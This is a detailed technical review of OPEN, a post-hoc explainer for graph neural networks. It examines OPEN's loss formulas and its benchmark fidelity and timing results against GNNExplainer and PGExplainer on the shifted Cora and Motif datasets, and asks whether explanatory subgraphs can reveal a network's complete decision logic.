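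If the code follows the printed formulas, L_RR and the last action rewards also hardly affect large subgraphs, because they use the subgraph's probability itself, while L_MI uses its logarithm. For example, a subgraph with 60 nodes and 100 edges, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00000005.

The hinge formula doesn't match its stated purpose of making the remainder a worse predictor. It adds the remainder's loss whenever that loss is higher than the explanation's, so minimising the formula would make the remainder a better predictor.

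The node count term depends on how well the subgraph preserves the prediction. When the subgraph's loss is higher than the full graph's, the term divides the excess size by the difference in loss. For example, a subgraph with nine nodes and a target of six is 50% too large. Its penalty is about 5 if the losses differ by 0.1, but only 0.25 if they differ by 2. OPEN therefore penalizes excess size more heavily once a subgraph nearly preserves the prediction.

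However, neither the hinge formula nor the node count formula contains the subgraph's probability. Once OPEN has drawn a hard subgraph, its node count and the network's loss on it are fixed numbers, so no gradient passes from them to the probabilities. These terms would have no effect unless the code linked them to the probabilities in some other way.

The user's limits are therefore important for keeping explanations small. Zhang and colleagues set 15 to 60 nodes and an edge density of 0.35 on Cora, and 5 to 7 nodes and a density of 0.1 on Motif. The Motif range is close to the size of common planted patterns, such as the five-node house. On a new dataset, a user would not know the pattern size in advance.

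### Explaining a new graph

To explain a new graph, OPEN assigns it to the nearest environments, encodes it, and computes the node and edge probabilities. It then combines these probabilities into one score per edge and keeps the highest-scoring edges and the nodes they touch, rather than sampling edges. The embeddings z_i and z_G may still be random unless the implementation uses their means.

The density setting largely determines how many edges OPEN keeps. With a density of 0.35, OPEN keeps 350 edges of a 1,000-edge graph, even if two would be enough to preserve the prediction.

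Sorting a graph's m edges takes O(m log m) time. For sampling during training, Zhang and colleagues give O(n · max_iter), where n is the number of nodes and max_iter is the maximum number of sampling rounds. This assumes more nodes than edges, but their graphs have more edges than nodes, averaging about 449 nodes and 3,258 edges in Cora and 26 nodes and 70 edges in Motif, so sampling time also depends mainly on the number of edges.

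### How the three methods differ

The three methods all use a distribution over subgraphs, but only OPEN runs the network on hard subgraphs while it learns.

| | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | OPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network receives during optimisation | One weighted graph per step | Randomly weighted graphs | Hard subgraphs |
| Where randomness enters | Starting mask and, in the paper, hidden feature values | Edge weights | Embeddings, then the choice of nodes and edges |
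| How the learning signal returns | Gradient through the network to the mask | Gradient through the network to the explainer network | Label match or loss difference, applied to the subgraph's probability |
| What the explainer shares between graphs | Nothing | One edge-scoring network | Encoders, decoders and environment embeddings |
| How it selects the final edges | By weight | By weight | By combined node and edge probability |

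### Edge weights and internal access

Zhang and colleagues describe OPEN as "prerequisite-free", meaning that it does not require access to the network's internals or need the network to accept learned edge weights.

An explainer that multiplies edges by mask weights can change the meaning of a graph whose edge weights already hold real data, such as the number of shares an investor owns in a company. For example, multiplying 500 shares by a mask weight of 0.3 turns the edge into a holding of 150 shares. OPEN either keeps the edge with all 500 shares or removes it.

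OPEN needs access to the target network's internal values because it uses the network to turn each graph into node embeddings, both in training and when it explains a new graph. A service that returns only predictions would not provide these embeddings. PGExplainer relies on the same kind of embeddings.

OPEN does need less access to the network than PGExplainer in one respect, because its sampling losses use only the network's outputs, while PGExplainer has to pass gradients back through the network. A separate encoder could in principle replace the target network's embeddings, since L_MI works with any source of probabilities. That version would be much closer to the claim, but the explainer would lose direct information about what the network computed for each node.

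### Other work on environments and distribution shift

Zhang and colleagues describe OPEN as the first method to infer and partition a dataset's whole sample space into environments. Wang and colleagues note that GIL had already inferred environments by clustering, to train classifiers that work under distribution shift. DIR creates new distributions by intervening on the non-causal part of a graph. According to Zhang and colleagues' paper on the Explanation-Generalization Score, CIT moves nodes between clusters to imitate new environments.

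Wang and colleagues' own method, GRBE, also samples hard edges. It mixes the environment parts of different graphs and attaches the result to the part it has linked to the label. Its environment parts formed 34 clusters on the dataset where GREA's formed five. But GRBE, GIL, DIR and CIT all train a new classifier rather than explain an existing one. OPEN differs from them by using inferred environments in a post-hoc explainer.

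Most recent post-hoc explainers use different approaches from OPEN. Soft masks give edges fractional weights, but the networks being explained were trained on whole edges. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces STORE, which addresses this mismatch by training a substitute network that can handle fractional weights. OPEN avoids the mismatch by sampling hard subgraphs.

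Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space*, object to relying on labels at all. Many different structures can lead to the same label, so a matching label is weak evidence that the explainer has found the right one. This criticism applies directly to L_MI. Their method, IDEA, compares the network's internal representation of the subgraph with that of the full graph. It first learns a set of typical representations, called prototypes, that preserve the network's predictions, and separates them from structure that does not affect the label. It then trains the explainer so that the subgraph and the full graph resemble the same prototypes. Across four real molecular datasets and BA-2Motifs, IDEA improved AUC by 4.45% on average. Comparing representations provides a richer learning signal than OPEN's label matching,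 but it explicitly requires the internal access that OPEN was meant to avoid.

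## Fidelity and cost compared under distribution shift

Zhang and colleagues tested OPEN against ten other explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, on graphs that differ from the training data. On a citation network, OPEN's explanations were much more faithful than PGExplainer's but less faithful than GNNExplainer's. On artificial graphs with planted patterns, no method was clearly best, and these scores may be a poor measure of the explanations.

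### The datasets and the two kinds of shift

Zhang and colleagues took their data from two of the 11 graph datasets in *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark whose test data differ from the training data in a controlled way.

- Cora is a citation network. The GOOD version has 19,793 papers and 126,842 edges, according to *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026), and the task is to sort the papers into 70 classes. Zhang and colleagues cut out one neighbourhood per paper and treat each as a separate graph.
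- Motif is a set of 30,000 artificial graphs. Each joins a base (wheel, tree, ladder, star or path) to a pattern (house, cycle or crane), and only the pattern determines the label.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to the labels stays the same. In Motif, each training graph has a wheel, tree or ladder as its base, while each test graph has a path. The shift can also be in graph size, for which *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) gives ranges of 6 to 45 nodes for training and 68 to 155 for testing. In Cora, the shift is either in a paper's number of citation links (its degree) or in the number of different words it uses.

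In a concept shift, an irrelevant property correlates with the label during training but not during testing. Gui and colleagues pair house motifs with wheel bases, cycles with trees and cranes with ladders in 95% to 99% of cases in the training environments, and drop the pairing in the test set. A network can learn to recognise the wheel instead of the house, and then fail when houses appear on other bases.

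The comparison covers eight cases, combining two datasets, two kinds of shift and two shifted properties per dataset. The network being explained is a three-layer graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message.

### Results for the three methods

Both fidelity scores below use labels, so they measure the share of predictions that change. Zhang and colleagues report subgraph sizes and times only for the four covariate cases. The times are for 100 explanations.

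| Covariate shift | Method | fid+ ↑ | fid− ↓ | GEF ↓ | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, degree | GNNExplainer | 0.605 | 0.140 | 0.014 | 47% | 23% | 24.5 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.255 | 0.501 | 0.068 | 52% | 24% | 48.1 |
| | OPEN | 0.570 | 0.332 | 0.028 | 43% | 21% | 7.3 |
| Cora, word | GNNExplainer | 0.744 | 0.123 | 0.007 | 40% | 18% | 25.1 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.202 | 0.588 | 0.071 | 49% | 20% | 49.0 |
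| | OPEN | 0.693 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 54% | 36% | 28.0 |
| Motif, base | GNNExplainer | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.050 | 93% | 50% | 19.3 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.056 | 28% | 17% | 1.0 |
| | OPEN | 0.011 | 0.193 | 0.054 | 34% | 16% | 8.6 |
| Motif, size | GNNExplainer | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.0001 | 90% | 48% | 28.5 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.041 | 0.254 | 0.006 | 26% | 15% | 1.0 |
| | OPEN | 0.012 | 0.112 | 0.002 | 23% | 10% | 3.7 |

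| Concept shift | Method | fid+ ↑ | fid− ↓ | GEF ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, degree | GNNExplainer | 0.746 | 0.108 | 0.007 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.185 | 0.538 | 0.074 |
| | OPEN | 0.615 | 0.284 | 0.020 |
| Cora, word | GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.094 | 0.005 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.079 |
| | OPEN | 0.617 | 0.282 | 0.020 |
| Motif, base | GNNExplainer | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
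| | OPEN | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| Motif, size | GNNExplainer | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.004 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.170 | 0.539 | 0.104 |
| | OPEN | 0.073 | 0.369 | 0.089 |

### Cora

OPEN beats PGExplainer on all three scores in all four Cora cases, usually by a wide margin. Under the covariate shift in degree, the network changes its prediction for 33% of papers when it receives only OPEN's subgraph, compared with 50% for PGExplainer's. The two methods keep a similar share of the edges here, so subgraph size does not explain the difference.

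GNNExplainer beats both PGExplainer and OPEN on all three scores in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues list it separately from the main comparison, in a group labelled "ideal performance for reference", reasoning that a shift cannot affect a method with no training set. They calculate OPEN's percentage improvements only against other trained explainers.

That grouping helps show which trained explainer copes best with new data, but someone who needs explanations can also use GNNExplainer, which needs no training. Under the covariate shift in word diversity, GNNExplainer's subgraphs had half as many edges as OPEN's and changed fewer than half as many predictions. GNNExplainer was also slightly faster, taking 25.1 seconds compared with 28.0 for OPEN. Under the shift in degree, OPEN was 3.3 times faster than GNNExplainer, but its subgraphs changed 33% of predictions, compared with 14% for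 GNNExplainer's.

The reference group also includes a much simpler method, which reads off the attention weights the network has already learned. Under the covariate shift in degree, it did about as well as OPEN, with a fid+ of 0.575 and a fid− of 0.328, while keeping 19% of the edges and taking 0.6 seconds. OPEN's score in this case is therefore not hard to reach for this type of network. The simpler method is not a dependable substitute, however, because it did far worse than OPEN in the other three Cora cases, with a fid− of 0.57 to 0.63.

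### Does OPEN's lead come from handling the shift?

Zhang and colleagues say OPEN outperforms PGExplainer because it covers more distributions. Testing that would require running both methods on Cora without any shift. If PGExplainer did well there and badly on the shifted data, the shift would explain the poor results. They do not report this comparison, so PGExplainer might do badly on Cora even without a shift.

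The sizes of the shifts offer some indirect evidence. Gui and colleagues measured how much accuracy a standard graph convolutional network loses in each case:

| Cora case | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | PGExplainer's fid− | OPEN's fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, degree | 16.0 | 0.501 | 0.332 |
| Concept, degree | 8.2 | 0.538 | 0.284 |
| Covariate, word | 5.6 | 0.588 | 0.267 |
| Concept, word | 1.5 | 0.554 | 0.282 |

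Something other than the shift probably accounts for much of PGExplainer's poor performance. PGExplainer changes 55% of predictions even when the shift lowers the network's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and its fid− is best where the shift lowers accuracy most. OPEN's lead is also smallest there.

This evidence is weak because the accuracies were measured on a different network, and a drop in accuracy only roughly indicates how unfamiliar the graphs are to an explainer. Zhang and colleagues don't report their own network's accuracy.

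### Motif

On Motif, PGExplainer has a higher fid+ than OPEN in all four cases. OPEN has a clearly lower fid− in the two size cases, and PGExplainer has a lower one under the concept shift in bases. Under the covariate shift in bases, their fid− scores are almost equal, at 0.193 and 0.195. Each covariate test set has 3,000 graphs, so this gap amounts to about six graphs if Zhang and colleagues scored all of them.

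Fid− may be a poor measure of explanation quality here. Under the covariate shift in bases, PGMExplainer, another method in the reference group, returned subgraphs with 7% of the nodes and almost no edges. Such subgraphs can't contain a house or a cycle, yet PGMExplainer's fid− was 0.195, the same as PGExplainer's. Under the shift in size, it kept less than 0.1% of the edges and had a fid− of 0.124, close to OPEN's 0.112 and much better than PGExplainer's 0.254.

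The most likely reason is that the network gives most of the shifted graphs the same label, and also gives that label to a nearly empty graph. A subgraph can then preserve about 80% of the predictions without containing any evidence for them. PGMExplainer's results should be read with caution, though, because its fid+ is exactly 1 in all four Motif cases, which would mean that removing a small share of the nodes changed every prediction. The evaluation code may treat nearly empty graphs differently.

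GNNExplainer's low fid− on Motif comes with very large subgraphs, which keep 90% or more of the nodes and about half of the edges. PGExplainer and OPEN keep 10% to 17% of the edges. GNNExplainer's fid+ and fid− are also nearly equal in every Motif case, so the half of the edges it marks as important preserves the prediction about as often as the half it discards, which is what a random split would give.

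The libraries' default settings could produce this result. After 100 steps, the edge weights can still be close to their random starting values of around 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep roughly half of the edges, mostly by chance. This is only a possible cause, because Zhang and colleagues used library implementations but do not describe GNNExplainer's threshold. CF-GNNExplainer, which also fits a mask to each graph, kept about half of the edges in the covariate cases too, and its scores were almost the same as GNNExplainer's.

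Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that OPEN does poorly under the covariate shift in bases. They attribute this to a "two-level" shift in both the bases and the patterns, which their causal model does not allow for. But Gui and colleagues describe only the bases as changing, with the same three patterns in training and testing. OPEN's division into a label part and an environment part should handle such a shift well.

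GMT-sam, Chen and colleagues' method that trains on sampled subgraphs, did much better than OPEN in this case. Its fid− was 0.003, compared with 0.193 for OPEN, even though it kept only slightly more edges (19% against 16%).

Motif would also allow a direct check, because its planted patterns are known. Zhang and colleagues do not report an AUC or any other score against these patterns. They show a few example subgraphs from the base-shift data and write that every method except PGMExplainer found the relevant nodes, so OPEN has no advantage in finding the pattern in those examples. An AUC would not depend on how the network classifies a nearly empty graph, although the network does not always use the planted pattern.

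### Unequal subgraph sizes

Zhang and colleagues did not give every method the same number of edges. This matters because, in their appendix, fid+, fid− and GEF all tended to improve when they raised OPEN's density setting from 0.1 to 1, which made it keep more of each graph.

KRCW, another method in the reference group, had the best fid− of all the methods (0.039) under the covariate shift in degree, but it kept 99% of the edges and took 91 seconds per explanation.

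Subgraph size affects the comparison between OPEN and PGExplainer most under the covariate shift in word diversity, where OPEN kept 36% of the edges and PGExplainer kept 20%. Part of OPEN's lead may come from those extra edges, but size can't be the whole explanation, because GNNExplainer did better than OPEN while keeping 18%.

The size of OPEN's subgraphs under the degree shift is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues list a density setting of 0.35 for Cora, which matches the 36% under the word shift but not the 21% under the degree shift. The exact figure for the degree shift, 0.2092, is also listed for MixupExplainer in the same row of their results. The reason may be a coincidence, a different setting or a copying error. If OPEN kept 35% of the edges under the degree shift too, its subgraphs would be larger than PGExplainer's in both Cora cases for which sizes are available.

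Zhang and colleagues also claim that OPEN's subgraphs are more compact than PGExplainer's, with a node density up to 16.82% lower and an edge density 29.23% lower. The first figure is correct for the shift in degree, but the second is the reduction in *node* density compared with ProxyExplainer, from 0.613 to 0.434. OPEN's edge density was lower than PGExplainer's only under the shift in degree, by 11.4%. Under the shift in word diversity, OPEN kept 83% more edges than PGExplainer.

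Subgraph size also distorts the comparison most relevant to OPEN's claim to be "prerequisite-free". Zhang and colleagues consider GMT-sam the only baseline that works without access to the network's internals or learned edge weights, and they report that OPEN improves on it by an average of 356% on Cora. Most of that average comes from fid+, because GMT-sam's fid+ was only about 0.06. Dividing by such small values gives improvements of 913% and 975%, compared with 42% to 82% for fid− and GEF. GMT-sam's subgraphs contained only about 4% of the edges, and removing so few edges would probably change fewer predictions.

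### The "63.78 times" speed-up

Zhang and colleagues write that OPEN achieves "an average speedup of 63.78 times" over PGExplainer on Cora. Their own times do not support this:

| Covariate shift on Cora | PGExplainer | OPEN | Reduction in time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 48.07 s | 7.34 s | 84.7% | 6.6 times |
| Word | 48.96 s | 28.00 s | 42.8% | 1.7 times |

The two percentage reductions average 63.78%, so the paper presents a percentage as a multiple. PGExplainer takes 97.0 seconds to explain 100 papers from each case and OPEN takes 35.3, so OPEN is 2.7 times faster overall.

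On Motif, OPEN takes 8.6 times as long as PGExplainer under the shift in bases and 3.6 times as long under the shift in size. It is faster than GNNExplainer, by a factor of 2.2 under the shift in bases and 7.8 under the shift in size.

OPEN's time on Cora nearly quadruples between the two shifts, while GNNExplainer's and PGExplainer's barely change. MixupExplainer's time also rises about fourfold, from 8.2 to 33.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues do not explain these increases, so it is unclear which of OPEN's two times would be more typical for a new dataset.

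### Why is PGExplainer slow on Cora?

PGExplainer took about twice as long as GNNExplainer on Cora, although it is usually faster. Cora's large neighbourhoods should slow both methods down.

Other groups found a trained PGExplainer much faster than Zhang and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues measured between 0.4 and 6.5 milliseconds per explanation on six standard datasets, whereas Zhang and colleagues' figure for Cora works out at about 480 milliseconds. *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (2023) reports 0.02 to 0.09 seconds per graph for PGExplainer and 0.5 to 1.3 seconds for GNNExplainer on four datasets. Li and colleagues compared four explainers in the same computing environment and also found GNNExplainer the slowest.

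One possible explanation is that the Cora time includes PGExplainer's training. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) included training time and averaged the total over 100 nodes. On its version of Cora, PGExplainer took 0.45 seconds per node and GNNExplainer took 0.50. Zhang and colleagues' 0.48 seconds for PGExplainer is close to the 0.45 seconds reported there.

If training accounts for most of PGExplainer's 48 seconds, the user spends that time only once. OPEN takes 0.073 seconds per paper under the degree shift, so it would reach 48 seconds after about 650 explanations, even without counting its own training. Beyond that point, PGExplainer would take less total time.

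PGExplainer's time on Motif doesn't fit this explanation, because 10 milliseconds per graph is too short to include much training. The code may time predictions about nodes and whole graphs differently, or the implementation for nodes may be inefficient. Until someone identifies the cause, OPEN's speed advantage over PGExplainer on Cora is not good evidence about the methods themselves.

### Training time

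Zhang and colleagues do not report how long it takes to train OPEN or to sort the graphs into environments beforehand. They ran the experiments on one NVIDIA 4090D graphics card.

OPEN saves time over GNNExplainer only if its explanations are fast enough to make up for its training time. Under the covariate shift in degree, OPEN saves 0.17 seconds per paper. It would need about 3,500 explanations to make up for every ten minutes of training, and about 21,000 to make up for an hour, which is more than the number of papers in Cora. Under the shift in word diversity, OPEN would never make up for its training time, because it takes longer than GNNExplainer to produce each explanation.

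Training can account for almost all the time a trained explainer takes. In *PAGE* (2024), PGExplainer took 340 seconds to train on the Mutagenicity molecules and 0.35 seconds to produce its explanations, while GNNExplainer took 534 seconds to produce its own. Including training time reduces PGExplainer's speed advantage from a factor of about 1,500 to 1.6.

### No error bars

Zhang and colleagues give a single value for each score, without a standard deviation or the number of runs. A different random seed could change the trained network, the clusters and the subgraphs that OPEN samples during training.

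Networks with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data can differ much more under distribution shift. Gui and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks on Motif. Their accuracy averaged 92.6% on familiar graphs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, and 68.7% on graphs with unfamiliar bases, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. An explainer may therefore be faithful to one such network and not to another.

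*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* trains both the network and the explainer from scratch under ten seeds, whereas many earlier studies varied only the explainer's seed.

OPEN beats PGExplainer on Cora in all four cases, by a large margin of 0.17 to 0.32 in fid−. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, although the four cases share a dataset and a type of network. The differences on Motif are small, and the order of the methods could easily change in another run.

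### What the environments contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of OPEN matter by disabling them one at a time. They ran this ablation only on Motif, with test graphs that had the same kinds of base as the training graphs, because the network's predictions are less certain on shifted graphs. The ablation therefore measures what the environments contribute without distribution shift.

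| Version of OPEN | fid+ ↑ | fid− ↓ | GEF ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.035 | 0.234 | 0.133 |
| One environment instead of several | 0.143 | 0.650 | 0.195 |
| Without the label-matching loss, L_MI | 0.069 | 0.505 | 0.105 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 0.070 | 0.303 | 0.133 |
| Without last action rewards | 0.072 | 0.297 | 0.135 |
| Without reconstruction regularisation, L_RR | 0.072 | 0.277 | 0.137 |

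Putting all the graphs in one environment raises fid− from 0.234 to 0.650, the largest change in the table. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that dividing the graphs helps OPEN learn how the network behaves on different distributions.

However, a fid− of 0.650 is close to what an explainer would get if its subgraphs contained no useful information. Motif has three classes. If the network predicts them about equally often on familiar graphs and gives every uninformative subgraph the same label, two-thirds of its predictions will change, for a fid− of 0.667. OPEN with one environment therefore seems to have failed almost completely, even on the kinds of graph it was trained on. Missing a few unusual distributions would not have such a large effect, so using one environment may have disrupted training in some other way.

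Using one environment removes the clustering, but it also prevents OPEN from mixing node embeddings from different environments and leaves it fewer environment embeddings to learn. Assigning the training graphs to five environments at random would be a useful control. If OPEN did just as well with random groups, the clusters would not be responsible for the improvement. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

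The complete method finds the most sufficient subgraphs in the table but also the least necessary ones. Every reduced version has a higher fid+, and the version with one environment has a fid+ of 0.143, four times that of the complete method. Zhang and colleagues don't give the subgraph sizes for this experiment, so some of the difference could be due to size.

Removing L_MI gives the second-largest increase in fid− but improves GEF from 0.133 to 0.105, as expected given that L_MI rewards only the label.

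The evidence on whether last action rewards help is inconsistent. Removing them raises fid− from 0.234 to 0.297, which suggests they help. But in a separate test in the appendix, fid− rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues gave these rewards more weight, which suggests they hurt. Both results could be right if a small weight is best or if the tests used different data.

### Independent tests

Only OPEN's developers appear to have published tests of it. The comparison with PGExplainer and GNNExplainer therefore relies on their runs, which used two datasets and one type of network.

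*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares explainers on ten tasks, with 100 predictions per task, and records how long each explainer takes. It leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX under selection rules that include a requirement for an explicit open-source licence, so its results cannot be used to check the unusual PGExplainer times on Cora.

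## Whether explanatory subgraphs reveal a model's decision logic

Researchers use "decision logic" for at least three different things. Suppose a network labels a molecule mutagenic.

- The *reason for the prediction* is the part of this molecule that led to the label, such as a nitro group.
- The *class rule* states which patterns lead to the label in general, such as "the molecule contains a nitro group or an amino group".
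- The *complete behaviour* is what the network predicts for every possible graph, including graphs unlike its training data. A network might follow the nitro-or-amino rule on ordinary molecules but label every molecule with more than 200 atoms mutagenic.

GNNExplainer tries to explain one prediction at a time. Its prototypes are a step towards a rule for a whole class, but a prototype is only a typical subgraph and doesn't show how patterns combine through "and", "or" or "not".

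PGExplainer is harder to classify. It uses one explainer network to score the edges of every graph, so what it learns applies beyond a single prediction. But nobody can read the network's few thousand parameters as a decision rule, and the user still receives one subgraph per graph. When NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020, the meta-reviewer asked Luo and colleagues not to describe their work as "global explanations".

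Zhang and colleagues claim much more for OPEN, which they say captures "nearly complete decision logic" across the whole space of graphs. Their formal definition of the task is narrower, because it covers only explanations of individual predictions. Given test graphs that differ from the training graphs, the explainer has to find a subgraph of each one that explains the network's prediction.

GNNExplainer can also attempt this task, since it can fit a mask to any graph. Zhang and colleagues write that methods fitting each graph separately "cannot learn the decision logic of the GNNs". Yet they use the fidelity of these same methods as the ideal score, meaning the score of an explainer that has fully learned the logic. This is a reasonable target for the quality of individual subgraphs, but if a method can reach it without learning any decision logic, the score does not measure whether an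 explainer has learned that logic.

### Different rules with the same subgraphs

Two networks can follow different rules and still have the same explanatory subgraph for a given graph. In each row below, both rules give the graph the same label, and the smallest subgraph that preserves the label is the same under both.

| Two possible rules | Graph being explained | Smallest sufficient subgraph | Graph on which the rules disagree |
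|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if there is a house; positive if there is a house or a six-node ring | One house, no ring | The house | One ring, no house |
| Harmless unless there is a nitro group; harmless unless there is a nitro or amino group | Neither group | Any single atom | An amino group only |
| Mutagenic with at least three nitro groups; mutagenic with exactly three | Three nitro groups | All three groups | Four nitro groups |
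| Positive if there is at least one edge; positive if no node is isolated | A triangle | Any single edge | One edge and a separate node |

In the house example, collecting explanations from many graphs can show whether the network also accepts rings. If it does, the ring will appear as the explanation for graphs that contain only a ring.

Pooling the explanations cannot separate the two rules in the example with edges and isolated nodes. Azzolin and colleagues prove that these rules have exactly the same smallest explanations for every graph on which they agree. A user could tell the rules apart by running the network on a graph with one edge and a separate node, but that test relies on the predictions alone, so the subgraphs would add nothing.

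A subgraph can also preserve a prediction without showing the reason for it. For example, in a graph of three nodes where only two are connected, a network might predict "negative" because the third is isolated. A user would expect the third node as the explanation, but any of the three nodes is isolated once it is cut out of the graph, so each one preserves the prediction equally well.

Azzolin and colleagues also study a stricter definition, the prime implicant explanation, which must preserve the prediction no matter how much of the original graph is added back. This definition distinguishes the two rules in the triangle. One edge is still enough under the "at least one edge" rule, but the "no isolated node" rule needs two, because adding back only the third node to a single edge would leave that node isolated. However, prime implicant explanations are intractable to find in general and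 can be very large.

Explanatory subgraphs can fail to show that a prediction depends on a pattern being absent, even when researchers know the intended rule. BAMultiShapes is a dataset of 1,000 artificial graphs built to test methods that extract rules. According to *GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024), a graph is positive if it contains exactly two of three patterns: a house, a grid and a wheel. For a graph with a house and a grid, the smallest sufficient subgraph is those two patterns, which doesn't show that adding a wheel would reverse the prediction. A graph with all three patterns is negative, and so is almost any fragment of it, including a single node.

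Knowing how a network combines messages can narrow down the rules it could have learned. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, works out what several restricted families of network can express. One family can express "this node does not have label A" but not "exactly k neighbours have this property" or "the number of neighbours is even". Networks that take the maximum of their messages cannot apply thresholds to the number of neighbours, because the maximum is the same whether one neighbour sends a value or five do. A user can therefore rule out counting rules for these networks without running an explainer.

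### OPEN's claim of near-complete logic

Zhang and colleagues' case for OPEN depends on three premises:

1. The training graphs reveal the environments that new graphs could come from.
2. OPEN's clusters match those environments.
3. If the network gives the sampled subgraphs the same labels as the full graphs, OPEN has learned the network's logic.

Training graphs cannot show what an environment is like if none of them came from it. In the Motif test with shifted bases, for example, the training graphs do not determine how the network treats the new base.

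OPEN tries to extend its coverage by mixing node embeddings from different environments. Chen and colleagues show how a related approach can fail in DIR and GREA. These methods take the part of one graph that they identify as determining its label, attach it to the rest of another graph, and keep the first graph's label. Suppose the true pattern agrees with the label in 75% of training graphs and the base, meaning the rest of the graph, agrees in 85%. If the method mistakes the base for the pattern, the base still agrees with the label in 85% of the new graphs, but the true pattern agrees in only 50%, which is chance. The artificial environments then make the mistake harder to correct. OPEN mixes embeddings and leaves the network frozen, so these figures do not apply to it, but its mixing also depends on inferring the environments correctly.

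The impossibility result that Chen and colleagues proved for graphs is a problem for the premise about clusters. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *ZIN*, for data in general, that without extra assumptions or information nobody can learn from pooled data which features are stable. Their method uses additional information about each example to infer the environments.

Neither result proves OPEN's clusters wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that a suitable extra assumption is often realistic. In molecules, for instance, the way chemists collect data makes it unlikely that a functional group would be the stronger clue to the label in some settings and the scaffold in others. But users have to justify such an assumption from what they know about the data, because the clustering cannot test it.

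Even perfect clusters would describe the data rather than the network, because OPEN's clustering never uses the network's predictions. If a network predicts "mutagenic" only for molecules with at least ten bonds, its predictions change at that threshold whether or not the molecules on either side came from different sources. The boundaries between OPEN's clusters need not fall there.

A subgraph that preserves the model's predicted label is weak evidence of the model's decision rule, because the whole graph always preserves that label. A size limit excludes the whole graph, but the two rules in each pair in the table above have the same smallest label-preserving subgraphs, so small subgraphs that preserve the label cannot identify the rule. OPEN's subgraphs also failed to preserve more than a quarter of the model's predictions on Cora.

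In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues call OPEN a "major breakthrough" for uncovering nearly complete decision logic, but they also list as a limitation that it is difficult to verify whether OPEN has captured the complete logic across all distributions. "Nearly complete" is therefore their interpretation of the fidelity scores, since they did not measure completeness.

### Can anyone verify completeness?

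A rule describes a network completely only if it gives the same output as the network on every graph. Tests on sample graphs can find a difference but cannot show that none exists.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can settle such questions for every network that classifies whole graphs, if the graphs can be any size and their node labels are expressive enough. This holds even for the very simple candidate rule that the network gives all these graphs the same label. For node predictions, an algorithm exists if the number of neighbours a node can have is limited.

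Real applications usually have such limits. In a molecule, for example, each atom has only a few bonds. But an algorithm that can solve a problem may still take far too long. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (2026) proves the result in its title, so no algorithm for that problem is fast in every case.

*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) considers networks that store numbers with limited precision, as real computers do. Limiting the number of nodes makes verification easier in theory, although it remains coNP-complete. In the experiments, verification took dramatically longer for graphs with two nodes than for graphs with one. Completeness is therefore not yet feasible with any explainer for a network that classifies ordinary molecules.

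### RCExplainer and the network's own boundaries

A more modest aim is to find logic that many predictions share. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, do this with RCExplainer. Like OPEN, it sorts training graphs into groups, but it bases the groups on the network's own decision boundaries:

1. Run the network on the training graphs and record each graph's embedding just before the final layers.
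2. Sample some of the boundaries between classes. With activations such as ReLU, these boundaries consist of flat pieces. For a given graph, the gradient of the gap between the two highest class scores gives the equation of one piece.
3. Choose a few boundaries that enclose many graphs with the same predicted label and as few others as possible. Set those graphs aside and repeat until every graph belongs to a region.
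4. Train a small network to score edges. The explanatory subgraph should stay on the same side of every boundary as the full graph, and the remainder should cross at least one.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, x and y, and a "mutagenic" region has the boundaries x = 0.5 and y = 0.2. A molecule at (0.9, 0.8) lies above both boundaries, as does a subgraph at (0.7, 0.4). If the remainder of the molecule is at (0.1, 0.6), it lies on the other side of the x = 0.5 boundary. The subgraph therefore does well on both parts of the loss. Unlike the losses of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, this loss rewards necessity as well as sufficiency.

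On BA-2Motifs and two molecular datasets, removing the edges RCExplainer selected lowered the network's confidence more than removing those selected by any other method, at every explanation size tested. A version of RCExplainer that used the network's confidence in place of the boundaries did significantly worse, so the boundaries helped. RCExplainer's explanations also changed the least when Bajaj and colleagues added noise to the graphs, although PGExplainer was about as stable on Mutagenicity. RCExplainer and PGExplainer each took about 0.01 seconds to explain a new graph.

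Like PGExplainer, RCExplainer still gives the user a set of edges for each graph rather than a rule. Its regions describe something many predictions have in common, but only in terms of embedding values, which have no obvious chemical meaning. The regions also cover only the network's final layers, not the message passing that produced the embeddings.

### GraphTrail and its dependence-free formulas

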